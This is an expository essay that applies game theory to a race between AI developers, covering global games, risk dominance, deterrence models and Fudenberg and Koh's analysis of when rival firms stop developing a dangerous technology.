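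*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced the global game, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player gets only a slightly noisy private signal of them. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with Carlsson and van Damme's example of two investors. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, both investing and neither investing are equilibria. If each investor has only a private estimate of θ, each invests when its estimate is above one half and stays out when it is below.

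### Deleting from both ends

Suppose that in the running example, every danger level in a wide range is equally likely at the start. Each firm then runs its own tests and gets an estimate of the danger that is off by at most 0.01 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The firms know how accurate each other's tests are, but not the results.

A firm with an estimate above 0.5 waits whatever it expects its rival to do. Suppose A's estimate is 0.49. A would deploy if it were sure that B would, but there is a 12.5 percent chance that B's estimate is above 0.5 and B will wait. The chance that B deploys is therefore at most 87.5 percent. A needs that chance to be at least 98 percent before it will deploy, so A waits too. The same reasoning works down to an estimate of about 0.485, where there is only a 3 percent chance that B's estimate is above 0.5.

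We have now ruled out deploying at every estimate above 0.485, so we can repeat the argument from there. We can also work upwards from 1/3, because a firm with an estimate below 1/3 deploys regardless of what its rival does. A firm with an estimate of 0.34 sees a 22 percent chance that its rival's estimate is below 1/3 and that the rival will therefore deploy. It would hold back only if the chance of the rival deploying were below 9 percent, so it deploys.

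| Round of deletion | Firms wait if their estimate is above | Firms deploy if their estimate is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.461 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

To see where the two columns meet, suppose the upper cut-off has fallen to k. A firm whose estimate is exactly k thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees at most an even chance that the rival will deploy. If the firm would rather wait at those odds, so would a firm with a slightly lower estimate, and the cut-off can fall further. It stops only when a firm that gives its rival even odds of deploying is indifferent. The lower cut-off stops rising at the same point, where tolerable doubt is one half:

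(3p − 1) / (2p²) = 1/2, or 3p − 1 = p².

The solution is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, which is also where the outcome of the email game changed. (With errors of up to 0.01, the cut-off is slightly lower, at 0.381.)

If the danger were common knowledge, the firms could stop together as soon as it passed 0.333. With private estimates they race until 0.382, however accurate the estimates are. Suppose the danger is 0.36 and both firms estimate it correctly. Each knows that the danger is at least 0.35, so each knows that both would be better off waiting. But firm A can't rule out that firm B's estimate is 0.34, and a firm with that estimate can't rule out a danger of 0.33. Both deploy, and each expects −1.18 instead of the 0 it would get if both waited.

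Private estimates help the firms at higher danger levels. When the danger is between 0.382 and 0.5, firms that share common knowledge of it might both wait or both deploy, but firms with private estimates will only wait. If the danger rose by one percentage point a month, firms with private estimates would stop almost five months after they first could have, and almost a year before waiting became dominant.

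### Risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between two equilibria. When the players are identical, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is better against a rival equally likely to take either action. In the running example, the risk-dominant equilibrium is for both players to wait above 0.382 and for both to deploy below it.

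If the players differ, we multiply what each would lose by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Suppose A would lose 2.5 in a disaster and B would lose 2. At a danger level of 0.36, A would lose 0.26 and B 0.08 by departing alone from joint waiting, and A would lose 0.064 and B 0.179 by departing alone from joint deployment. The product is 0.021 for joint waiting and 0.011 for joint deployment, so both wait. The cut-off for both is now about 0.353, so A's greater caution makes B stop earlier as well.

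Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, iterated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise in the players' private estimates vanishes. The result doesn't depend on the exact distribution of the noise.

Morris and Shin show that many identical players can reach the same result by a simple rule. Each player estimates the state of the world, assumes that every possible share of the others is equally likely to act, and chooses the best response. Suppose each of four identical firms that deploys gains 1 for every rival that also deploys, but takes a loss that depends only on the danger and grows with it. Each firm gives a 25 percent chance each to zero, one, two or three rivals deploying, so it expects to gain 1.5 on average. It stops when the loss passes 1.5, although if the danger were common knowledge, the firms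 could all have stopped as soon as the loss was above zero.

This rule matters because the deletion can take many rounds. With errors of up to 0.001 instead of 0.01, the first round lowers the upper cut-off only from 0.500 to 0.498, so better tests require more rounds. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and assumes even odds, stops at 0.382 without going through these rounds.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that vanishing noise also leaves a single outcome in games with many players and actions, provided each player has more reason to take a higher action when others do. But outside the simple cases above, which outcome remains may depend on the details of the noise.

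### If deploying is never dominated

The downward deletion cannot start if the two systems share every fatal flaw. It requires danger levels at which a firm would wait even if its rival were sure to deploy, and there are none, because a second deployment adds no risk. The upward deletion still starts from 1/3. A firm's tolerable doubt is now (3p − 1)/(2p), which reaches one half at p = 0.5, so firms with estimates below 0.5 must deploy. Firms with estimates above 0.5 may wait, but deploying at every danger level is also an equilibrium. In this case, private estimates extend the race from 1/3 to at least 0.5, and no danger level guarantees that it stops.

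An outside rule could supply the missing starting point. Suppose a regulator would shut down any firm that deployed at a danger level above 0.8. A firm with an estimate just below 0.8 would know that its rival's estimate might be above 0.8, and the deletion would then continue down to 0.5. The rule would change what firms do at a danger level of 0.6, even though it wouldn't apply there. It would have this effect only if firms thought danger levels above 0.8 were possible and believed the regulator would act.

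### How fear spreads between rivals who differ

The firms in these examples are all unsure about the same thing, how dangerous the technology is. Rivals may also differ in unrelated ways, such as how much a leader values prestige or what else the money could pay for. Baliga and Sjöström built their 2004 model of an arms race on such differences.

Each of two countries has a cost of arming, c, that only it knows. A country caught unarmed loses d, which is more than any possible c, and being the only one to arm brings a small gain, μ. A country always arms if its cost is below μ, and otherwise would prefer that neither country armed.

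If μ is very small, a country with cost c arms when it thinks its rival will arm with probability at least c/d. Let F(c) be the probability that a country's cost is below c. If every type with a lower cost arms, a country with cost c faces a rival that arms with probability F(c). Arming therefore spreads to every type if F(c) is at least c/d for every possible cost, a requirement Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Evenly spread costs satisfy it, which is why even a 2 percent chance of recklessness made both firms deploy in the earlier example.

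Fear stops spreading if too few countries have low costs of arming. Suppose d is 10 and only 10 percent of countries have a cost below 4. A country with a cost of 4 arms only if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to arm. Even if every country with a lower cost armed, that chance would be only 10 percent, so this country doesn't arm.

Talking can create such a gap. Suppose costs are evenly spread between 0 and 8, d is 10 and μ is 0.01, so that one country in 800 would arm whatever its rival did. Without communication, both countries arm for certain. Now let each announce that it is a hawk or a dove before choosing. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the announcements depend on cost:

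| Type | Share with these numbers | Says | After two doves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very tough (lowest costs) | 6% | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | 2% | Hawk | Does not arise |
| Normal | 92% | Dove | Holds back |

If both countries call themselves hawks, both hold back, but if one calls itself a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. The fairly tough countries call themselves hawks because they care most about matching their rival, and once either country has done so, each knows what the other will do. The remaining countries are either very tough or normal, with none in between, so fear can't spread from one group to the other. Both countries hold back about 85 percent of the time, or 95 percent if only one country in 8,000 would always arm.

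The drawback for the normal countries is that they sometimes trust a very tough one that calls itself a dove. Baliga and Sjöström show that this happens in any equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races, because a country determined to arm won't reveal it. They also show that a simpler scheme, in which all the tougher countries call themselves hawks and all the others call themselves doves, always ends in an arms race.

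Hard evidence about one side's preferences would do more to prevent a race than announcements by both sides. Fear can't spread if one country's preferences are common knowledge. With the same numbers, if one country's cost is public and the other's is secret, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back more than 99 percent of the time. So if one AI developer could prove how it weighs danger against winning, that might be enough to stop the spiral.

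Test results are harder to exchange honestly. Morris and Shin find that players in the investment example can't simply tell each other the truth about their signals if each always gains when the other invests. A firm in the race likewise always gains when its rival waits, so if its tests show a danger level of 0.30, it plans to deploy but would like its rival to believe the figure is 0.45.

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that a player that expects its rival to be aggressive has more reason to be aggressive itself when players lose little from conflict and gain a large advantage by moving first. Otherwise, it has more reason to back down.

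### Deterrence when each side fears being second

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies global games to two armed groups that choose in each period between peace and a surprise attack. An attack starts a war that ends the game. A lone attacker gets F, its victim gets S, and each group gets W if both attack at once, where F > W > S. Lasting peace is worth V.

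If everyone knows the value of peace, V, then peace is possible as long as V is at least F, the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival. Only the temptation to attack a peaceful rival matters in this case, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel call it the predatory motive. When each group has its own slightly noisy estimate of V, peace requires V to exceed F + (W − S). The extra term is the preemptive motive, which is how much a group gains by attacking a rival that is about to attack. The preemptive motive still matters when the noise is so small that almost nobody is ever caught by surprise.

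More weapons can therefore make peace harder to keep. Suppose V is 10 and more weapons make war worse for everyone, as in this invented example:

| Weapons | F | W | S | Peace must be worth, if its value is common knowledge | Peace must be worth, with private estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few | 8 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Moderate | 7 | 2 | −3 | 7 | 12 |
| Overwhelming | −18 | −19 | −20 | −18 | −17 |

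Moderate weapons make attacking less tempting, but they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, so peace breaks down when estimates are private. With overwhelming weapons, war ruins everyone no matter who strikes first, and peace is possible again. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

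Their other results also depend on how much a group loses by being surprised. Two sides with very unequal forces can be more peaceful than two equal sides, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by striking first, provided the weaker side can still make an attack damaging to the attacker. Under common knowledge, a promise of late peacekeeping encourages war because it makes fighting less damaging to the attacker. With private estimates, the same promise can protect peace if a surprised group's position would otherwise keep getting worse.

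S, the loss from being beaten, has a similar effect in the running example. It doesn't affect the first threshold, but raising it from 1 to 1.5 raises the cut-off with private estimates from 0.382 to 0.429, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the cut-off to 0.333. Reducing the loss from defeat would therefore end the race sooner, even without reducing the prize or the danger.

In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, attacking is never a dominated action, because a group facing an aggressive rival always does better by attacking than by being surprised. Both groups attacking at once is therefore always an equilibrium. Joint deployment is likewise an equilibrium when the rivals' systems share every flaw. The model's conditions show when peace is possible, but the groups could still fail to achieve it.

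### When a public report outweighs private tests

Firms also read the same public reports, and these can bring back several equilibria. Morris and Shin add a public estimate to the investment example. If the public estimate has a standard deviation of τ and each private one has a standard deviation of σ, the equilibrium is sure to be unique only if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

In the running example, suppose the errors in the firms' private tests have a standard deviation of 0.01. A similar calculation shows that multiple equilibria can reappear once the standard deviation of the public report's error falls to about 0.02, when the report is still only half as accurate as the tests. If the tests became ten times more accurate, the report would have to become only about three times more accurate to have the same effect.

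A less accurate report leaves only one equilibrium but can still move the cut-off a long way. If the report's standard deviation is 0.027, a firm gives its own test 88 percent of the weight when it combines the two. When the report puts the danger at 0.45, firms wait if their combined estimate is above about 0.34. When the report puts it at 0.35, they keep racing up to about 0.43. In the second case, a firm whose own test shows 0.42 deploys, although it would have waited without the report. It gives the report little weight, but it knows that its rival has also read it and probably has a lower estimate.

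The economist Michael Chwe found indirect evidence that people value this property of public information. Advertisers pay more per viewer for a slot during the Super Bowl, when everyone knows that everyone else is watching. Chwe found that those who pay this premium tend to sell things people want because others have them, such as a type of computer, rather than things like batteries.

An official assessment of the danger could therefore have much more influence than its accuracy justifies. It could stop a race early if it is alarming, or prolong the race among firms that privately know better if it is reassuring. If the assessment is very precise, the firms would again have to trust each other.

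### Does the answer depend on the assumed beliefs?

A deeper objection is that the modeller chose the noise, and other small changes in beliefs can select any rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz proved this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), assuming that each action is dominant in some possible state of the world. For any action that is rationalizable in a model with finitely many types of player, there are players whose beliefs are almost the same as in that model, up to as many levels as we like, but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one.

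They illustrate this with two versions of the email game, which we can adapt to a danger level of 0.35. In the first, where the other possible level was 0.25 and messages rarely got lost, both firms had to deploy. In the second, suppose the other possible level is 0.60 and 80 percent of messages get lost. A firm that hears nothing now waits. A firm waiting for a confirmation is 83 percent sure that its last message got lost, so it waits too, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After fifty messages, a firm has the same dozens of levels of knowledge in both versions, but it must deploy in the first and wait in the second.

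An outside observer could never learn enough about the firms' beliefs to tell these cases apart. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that we can rely only on predictions that hold for every rationalizable action. The figure of 0.382 would then be one of many possible answers, produced by a particular kind of noise. Wang's *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2026) studies when similar conclusions hold in games that unfold over time, as a real race would.

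The two email games aren't equally plausible. Forcing the firms to deploy at 0.35 required the other danger level to have an initial probability of only about 1 in 750, while forcing them to wait requires about 1 in 6. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Kajii and Morris reached a different conclusion by counting two models as close only if their initial probabilities are also close. By that standard, a nearby model can force the risk-dominant choice but not the other one. Risk dominance therefore keeps its special status if the firms began with a shared view of what was likely. Weinstein and Yildiz have in mind situations where the players never had a shared view and each simply has its own beliefs.

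The theorem also needs a state in which waiting is dominant. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, identifies the actions that small changes in beliefs can select when some actions are not dominant in any state. If the firms' systems share every flaw, deploying is the only action that is dominant in some state, and it is also a firm's best response when its rivals deploy. Deploying is then the only rational choice under some beliefs, but waiting never is.

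Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, relax the assumption that all players can reason without limit. They find that in a class of models every strict equilibrium then survives small changes in beliefs. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by changing their action alone. Inside the assurance zone, joint waiting and joint deployment are both strict, so each could survive at 0.35 and at 0.45.

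These objections don't affect the two thresholds, because neither threshold depends on what a firm believes about its rival. The 0.382 cut-off is a prediction for firms that rely mainly on their own tests and have no better way to predict each other's plans.

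## Stopping when rivals are observed late or distrusted

In the running example, each firm chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In a real race, firms can watch each other for years, and a firm that stops can hope its rival will notice and stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how far such a race goes. They released the paper in July 2026 and revised it in August, and MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a further version from November.

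When the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke in favour of a joint pause, Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. In the model, no one can enforce such an agreement, so a firm stops only if stopping is in its own interest. Its decision depends on how soon its rival would notice that it had stopped, and on whether the firm thinks the rival would ever stop.

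### The model

Two firms develop the same technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. After stopping, a firm keeps earning from what it has built, but its profit shrinks for as long as its rival continues.

The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing, and it ends both firms' profits for good. The rate at which it strikes, λ, is called the hazard. A hazard of 0.5 a year means about a 0.5 percent chance of disaster in each hundredth of a year. The hazard depends only on the leader's technology and never falls as that technology advances. It is as if disaster struck when the leader's technology crossed some unknown level.

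The second firm adds no danger of its own, so stopping never becomes the dominant choice, however high the hazard gets. Waiting likewise never became dominant in the version of the running example where the two systems share every flaw.

### Why both firms stop in time if they can see each other

A firm racing alone should continue only if the percentage gain in its future profits is higher than the hazard. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison, because the firm earns its current profit either way.

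Fudenberg and Koh's stopping threshold is the first date at which this gain, measured when the two firms are level, is no higher than the hazard. In symbols, let π(x, y) be the profit of a firm at level x whose rival is at level y. The threshold is the first date t at which

∂ log π(x, y)/∂x ≤ λ(t), with x = y = t.

A firm that always believed its rival was about to stop would race until this date. That belief is too optimistic because the rival is still advancing.

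In an invented example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 percent a year. The hazard after t years is 0.1e^(0.4t), so it starts at 0.1 a year and reaches the threshold of 0.5 after 4.0 years. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, neither firm continues past that date in any equilibrium. This follows from the backward induction described earlier, since B will stop too if A stops at four years.

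The proof also has to show that A can't gain by racing on. At best, B stops anyway and A pulls ahead, but by the definition of the threshold, this is worth less to A than stopping. If B continues, A does even worse, because B's progress cuts A's profit and B may prolong the danger. The argument also covers a firm whose rival stopped much earlier, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's percentage gain from progress is no greater when its rival is further behind.

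At the threshold, A needs to know only B's payoffs and that B is rational and watching. This is iterated dominance with one round for each firm, however many there are.

The technology is already unsafe at the threshold. In the example, the chance of a disaster within four years is 63 percent. If the firms could commit to stopping together at the date best for both, they would stop after 2.3 years, when the hazard reaches 0.25, and the chance of disaster would be 31 percent. Between that date and the threshold, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would continue even if the other stopped. Seeing each other stop doesn't resolve this conflict of interest, though it does solve the problem of trust after the threshold.

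The threshold is an upper limit, and firms sometimes stop before they reach it. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a lower limit, which is the date at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. In my example the two limits coincide because a firm's percentage gain doesn't depend on its rival, so both firms stop at four years. The limits differ when firms compete for market share and a leader has less to gain the further ahead it gets. In one such example from the paper, the upper limit is about 3.5 years and the lower limit about 1.9, if we take the unit of time to be a year.

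A firm may then choose to stop early and let its rival win. With a large enough lead, the rival has little left to gain and also stops before the threshold, which ends the danger sooner. The two firms never stop at the same time before the threshold, because either would gain by continuing a little longer. In the August revision, Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms stop exactly at the threshold in every equilibrium if and only if stopping there together is worth more to a firm than being the first to stop at any earlier date. This condition is more likely to hold when a firm loses a lot by falling behind.

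When firms stop depends less on the level of profits than on how fast progress raises them. In an example where technology lowers production costs, firms in a larger market stop sooner. They already earn good margins, so further savings add proportionally less to the profits a disaster would destroy.

### When a rival notices late

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. News of a stop is always true, but it doesn't include the date of the stop. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

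To find out how fast the news has to be, Fudenberg and Koh look at a race that is already past the threshold, with a constant hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. The discount rate is r, and λ is greater than α, so a firm that knows its rival has stopped will stop too. They illustrate this with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. These values aren't estimates for a real technology. If the unit of time is a year, they mean a 63 percent chance of disaster in every year of racing. (The paper also requires r to be greater than α − β, which these values don't satisfy, but the hazard is high enough to keep all the payoffs below finite.)

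We can measure each payoff in multiples of a firm's current annual profit. If both firms stop now, each gets 1/r, or 10. If both race forever, profits grow at α − β but the firms discount them at r + λ, so each gets

V_race = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18.

A firm that stops first sees its profit fall at a rate β, with the danger still present, until its rival notices and stops. From then on its profit is constant and safe. Adding the two periods together gives

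V_first = (r + ω) / [r(r + λ + β + ω)].

If the rival never notices, ω is 0 and V_first is only 0.74. As the news gets faster, V_first rises towards 10. Stopping first becomes as good as racing forever when (r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) = r(r + λ + β + ω). Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a critical rate of

ω = rα / (λ − α + β).

With the paper's values, this rate is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years. Below this rate, racing forever is an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. Stopping today is also an equilibrium, because each firm will still stop if it expects the other to.

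A firm will tolerate an average delay of up to 15 years, even though each year of racing is more likely than not to end in disaster. At the critical rate, a firm that stops has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. It is still willing to stop because safety is worth 10 and racing is worth 1.18. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the firm would tolerate an average delay of only 7 years, because stopping first is less attractive when racing is less dangerous.

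A higher β also lowers the critical rate, because in this model a rival's progress hurts a firm whether or not the firm is racing, and stopping is the only way to end that progress. In the running example, a greater loss from being beaten instead prolongs the race, because only a firm that waits while its rival deploys bears the full loss.

### Each firm wants to stop second

Above the critical rate, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, if disaster doesn't strike first. But each firm would rather be the second to stop. If its rival has just stopped, a firm that races on until it hears the news gets

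V_wait = (r + ω) / [r(r + λ − α + ω)].

The only difference from V_first is that the firm's profit grows at α during the delay, instead of falling at β.

| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |
| 1 week | 9.77 | 9.90 |

Past the threshold, the race is a war of attrition, and the danger lasts as long as the firms hold out. But when news travels fast, firms gain little by holding out. The second firm gets ahead only during the delay, so its advantage is roughly proportional to 1/ω, while the loss from racing on together doesn't shrink as news gets faster. Firms therefore can't rationally hold out for long.

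Fudenberg and Koh turn this into a limit on the expected overshoot, meaning how far past the threshold the leader goes on average. If news is fast enough, the overshoot in every equilibrium is at most

1/ω + eΛ / [k(ω − ω*)], where ω* = eΛ(r + Λ)/k.

Here k is the slowest rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit, and Λ is an upper limit on the hazard plus that rate of loss. In the example k is 0.25 and Λ is 1.25. For large ω the limit is of order 1/ω, so halving the average delay roughly halves the limit.

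The limit is loose. With the paper's values, it applies only if the average delay is under 20 days. A delay of a week allows an expected overshoot of up to five months and a chance of disaster of up to 35 percent. A delay of a day lowers these limits to about 15 days and 4 percent. If the average delay is between 20 days and 15 years, the firms will eventually stop, but the result gives no limit on how long they take.

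### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm might be a reckless type that never stops. They measure trust by the odds ℓ that a rival is rational, which is the probability that it is rational divided by the probability that it is reckless. The probability that the rival is rational is then ℓ/(1 + ℓ), so odds of 0.25 mean a 20 percent chance.

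A firm that stops when its rival is reckless gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 from racing on, so misplaced trust lowers its payoff by 0.44. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how the firms try to stop.

One firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows. If the rival is rational, this gains V_first − V_race. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the odds are at least

ℓ_first = 0.44 / (V_first − V_race).

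Alternatively, both firms can plan to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to let the date pass and wait for proof that the other has really stopped. If the rival is rational, a firm that waits gets V_wait instead of 10. Keeping to the date is better if the odds are at least

ℓ_together = 0.44 / (10 − V_wait).

(This formula holds for average delays of up to four years with the paper's values. With slower news, the most tempting way to cheat is to stop slightly late, and the required odds stay at their four-year level of 0.074.)

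With an average delay of two years, ℓ_together is 0.096 and ℓ_first is 0.211, which divides the possible levels of trust into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, or both firms may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever is limited |

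In the middle zone, a firm will stop on a date when both firms expect to stop, but it won't stop first. Two rational firms could therefore keep racing until both are ruined, just because they had no shared expectation of when to stop.

In the high-trust zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (ℓ_first/ℓ)². Suppose the chance that a rational firm A would hold out forever, following B but never stopping first, is greater than ℓ_first/ℓ. Then B eventually gains by stopping first, because A will follow when it hears the news. So the race can last forever only if each firm's chance of holding out is at most ℓ_first/ℓ, and multiplying the two chances gives the bound.

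With a two-year delay, the limit is 4.4 percent if there is an even chance that the rival is rational, and 24 percent if the chance is 30 percent. These figures cover only races that never end. Disaster could still strike two rational firms while each waits for the other to go first, and the quadratic limit does not account for that delay.

### When faster news makes stopping harder

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes it safer to wait for proof, which undermines a plan to stop together. As the average delay shortens, ℓ_first falls and ℓ_together rises. At some levels of trust, improving monitoring therefore makes the outcome worse before making it better.

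Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, which is a probability of 8.3 percent. The table shows the value of each course of action. The values in the column for waiting hold if a rational rival keeps to the planned date.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
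| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so the firms can agree on a date and keep to it. With a one-year delay, each firm would rather wait for proof, so they can't keep to an agreed date. Stopping first still isn't worthwhile, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a six-month delay, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so a race that is certain to continue is no longer an equilibrium.

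The first change comes when ω reaches about 0.43, an average delay of 2.3 years, and the second when it reaches about 1.79, an average delay of just under seven months. Between these values, the firms would be better off if they noticed each other's decisions more slowly. The endless confirmations in the email game did similar harm because they also gave each firm a reason to wait until it had heard from the other.

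The improvement after the second change is gradual. With a six-month delay in news, the probability that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 90 percent. Even instant news lowers this maximum only to 30 percent at these odds. Instant news also rules out equilibria in which both firms stop at the same time, because each loses nothing by waiting a moment to see whether the other stops. Two rational firms are then sure to be saved only in equilibria where one stops first and the other follows. An agreement that relies on excellent monitoring may therefore need to specify who stops first.

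### How much distrust makes disaster certain?

Every equilibrium ends in disaster when firms trust each other too little to stop together or to stop first. The next table shows how sure a firm must be that its rival will never stop for every equilibrium to end this way. The first column of percentages uses the paper's values, and the second applies the same formulas with a hazard of 0.6 a year.

| Speed of news | Hazard of 1 a year | Hazard of 0.6 a year |
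| --- | --- | --- |
| Average delay of 4 years or more | 93% | 66% |
| The most harmful delay | 88% | 58% |
| Instant | 95% | 87% |

The most harmful delay is about 13 months with the higher hazard and 28 months with the lower one.

With the paper's values, firms have to be extremely pessimistic before restraint becomes impossible, largely because the assumed danger is so great. When racing on is almost worthless, stopping is worth the risk even if it offers only a small chance of safety. At a hazard of 0.6, a firm that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to be reckless may already be in a race that nobody can stop. As the hazard falls towards α, stopping together requires near certainty that the rival isn't reckless, just as the tolerable doubt in the running example falls to zero at the first threshold.

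The zones also matter mainly when the distrust is mistaken. If a firm is right that its rival has a 92 percent chance of being reckless, there is a 92 percent chance of disaster whatever the firm does. Trust and monitoring can save the firms only if both are rational. In the low-trust zone, two rational firms would ruin each other because each wrongly took the other for reckless.

### What changes if the assumptions do?

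Both firms in the model know the hazard and agree about it. Suppose instead that firm B in the four-year example thinks the hazard is half of what A thinks, and neither can persuade the other. If A stopped at its own threshold of four years, B would race on alone until 5.8 years, so A can't end the race by stopping. The proof still works, but only from the later date. If A is right about the danger, the chance of disaster by then is 89 percent instead of 63 percent. The same delay results if the firms agree about the danger but B gains twice as much from progress. The threshold of the firm that is more optimistic or has more to gain therefore limits the race.

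If firms kept their test results private, a rival's decision to stop might be evidence that the technology is dangerous, which would give a firm another reason to stop too.

The signals in the model are also unusually simple. A firm never receives a false report that its rival has stopped. Such a report could be worse than a late one, since it might lead the firm to stop while its rival raced on. The firm also never gets proof that its rival is still racing, though real firms often supply such proof by releasing a better product.

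Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that is higher when both firms are racing. The limit on the race then depends on the hazard from a single firm, because the last firm still racing compares its gain with the danger it creates alone. A firm that stops makes racing safer for its rival, which they conjecture could encourage the rival to race for longer. But the extra danger from a second racer can also restore the second threshold. In the constant-hazard example, a firm whose rival never stops would still stop if its own racing added more than α, or 0.5 a year, to the hazard.

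The assumption that matters most may be that the danger ends when development does. It suits a disaster that happens while a firm is building a more powerful system. It suits less well a system that remains dangerous for as long as it exists, for example because someone could steal or misuse it. In an alternative version of the model, the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms have stopped. Stopping then saves a firm only from further increases in the hazard, and the threshold becomes the first date at which the percentage gain from progress is no greater than

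λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A severe but constant hazard gives a firm no reason to stop, because it faces the same danger either way. In the four-year example, λ′ is 0.4λ, so this ratio is always below 0.4. The gain from progress is 0.5, so a firm would never stop, even if its rival already had.

Persistent danger doesn't always prolong the race. Suppose the hazard grows twice as fast, so that it equals 0.1e^(0.8t), and the other values stay the same. The table shows the threshold in years, with and without an additional constant hazard of 0.1.

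| Hazard | Danger ends when both stop | Danger persists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1e^(0.8t) | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1e^(0.8t) + 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

When danger persists and rises fast from a low level, firms stop sooner, because each step forward adds a risk they can never remove. But the additional constant hazard now makes them race for longer, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose". Warnings that a disaster is likely whatever anyone does could therefore weaken the case for stopping.

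Finally, a firm in this model cannot restart once it stops. In the August revision, Fudenberg and Koh defend this assumption by arguing that rebuilding the necessary teams and infrastructure might be too expensive. The proof depends on this assumption, which they drop in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

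## When a rival's progress is hidden and a pause can be reversed

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may doubt whether its rival will ever stop, but it always knows the progress of a rival that is still racing. Real firms often have to guess how far their rivals have got. Doubt about a rival's progress often makes firms in classic preemption games wait longer, and it can have the opposite effect to doubt about a rival's intentions.

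### Secret progress

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study two firms working on competing inventions. Each invention improves by random amounts at random times, and only the firm that owns it sees the improvements. Research costs money for as long as the race lasts. Either firm can end the race by patenting what it has, and the firm that patents first does better than the other.

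Each firm has to weigh the next improvement against the risk that its rival will patent first. The rival's plans depend on its beliefs about the firm, which change all the time, but Hopenhayn and Squintani show that in some equilibria each firm can follow a simple rule. It patents as soon as its invention is worth more than a threshold z(t), which falls over time. Inventions never get worse, so a rival that is still racing must have one worth less than today's threshold, and a firm doesn't need to know anything else about the rival's past.

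The threshold for patenting starts high because the rival has probably found very little yet. Later, a rival that hasn't patented is likely to be just short of the threshold, so one more improvement would lead it to patent. Each firm therefore becomes more afraid of being preempted as time passes and settles for a less valuable invention.

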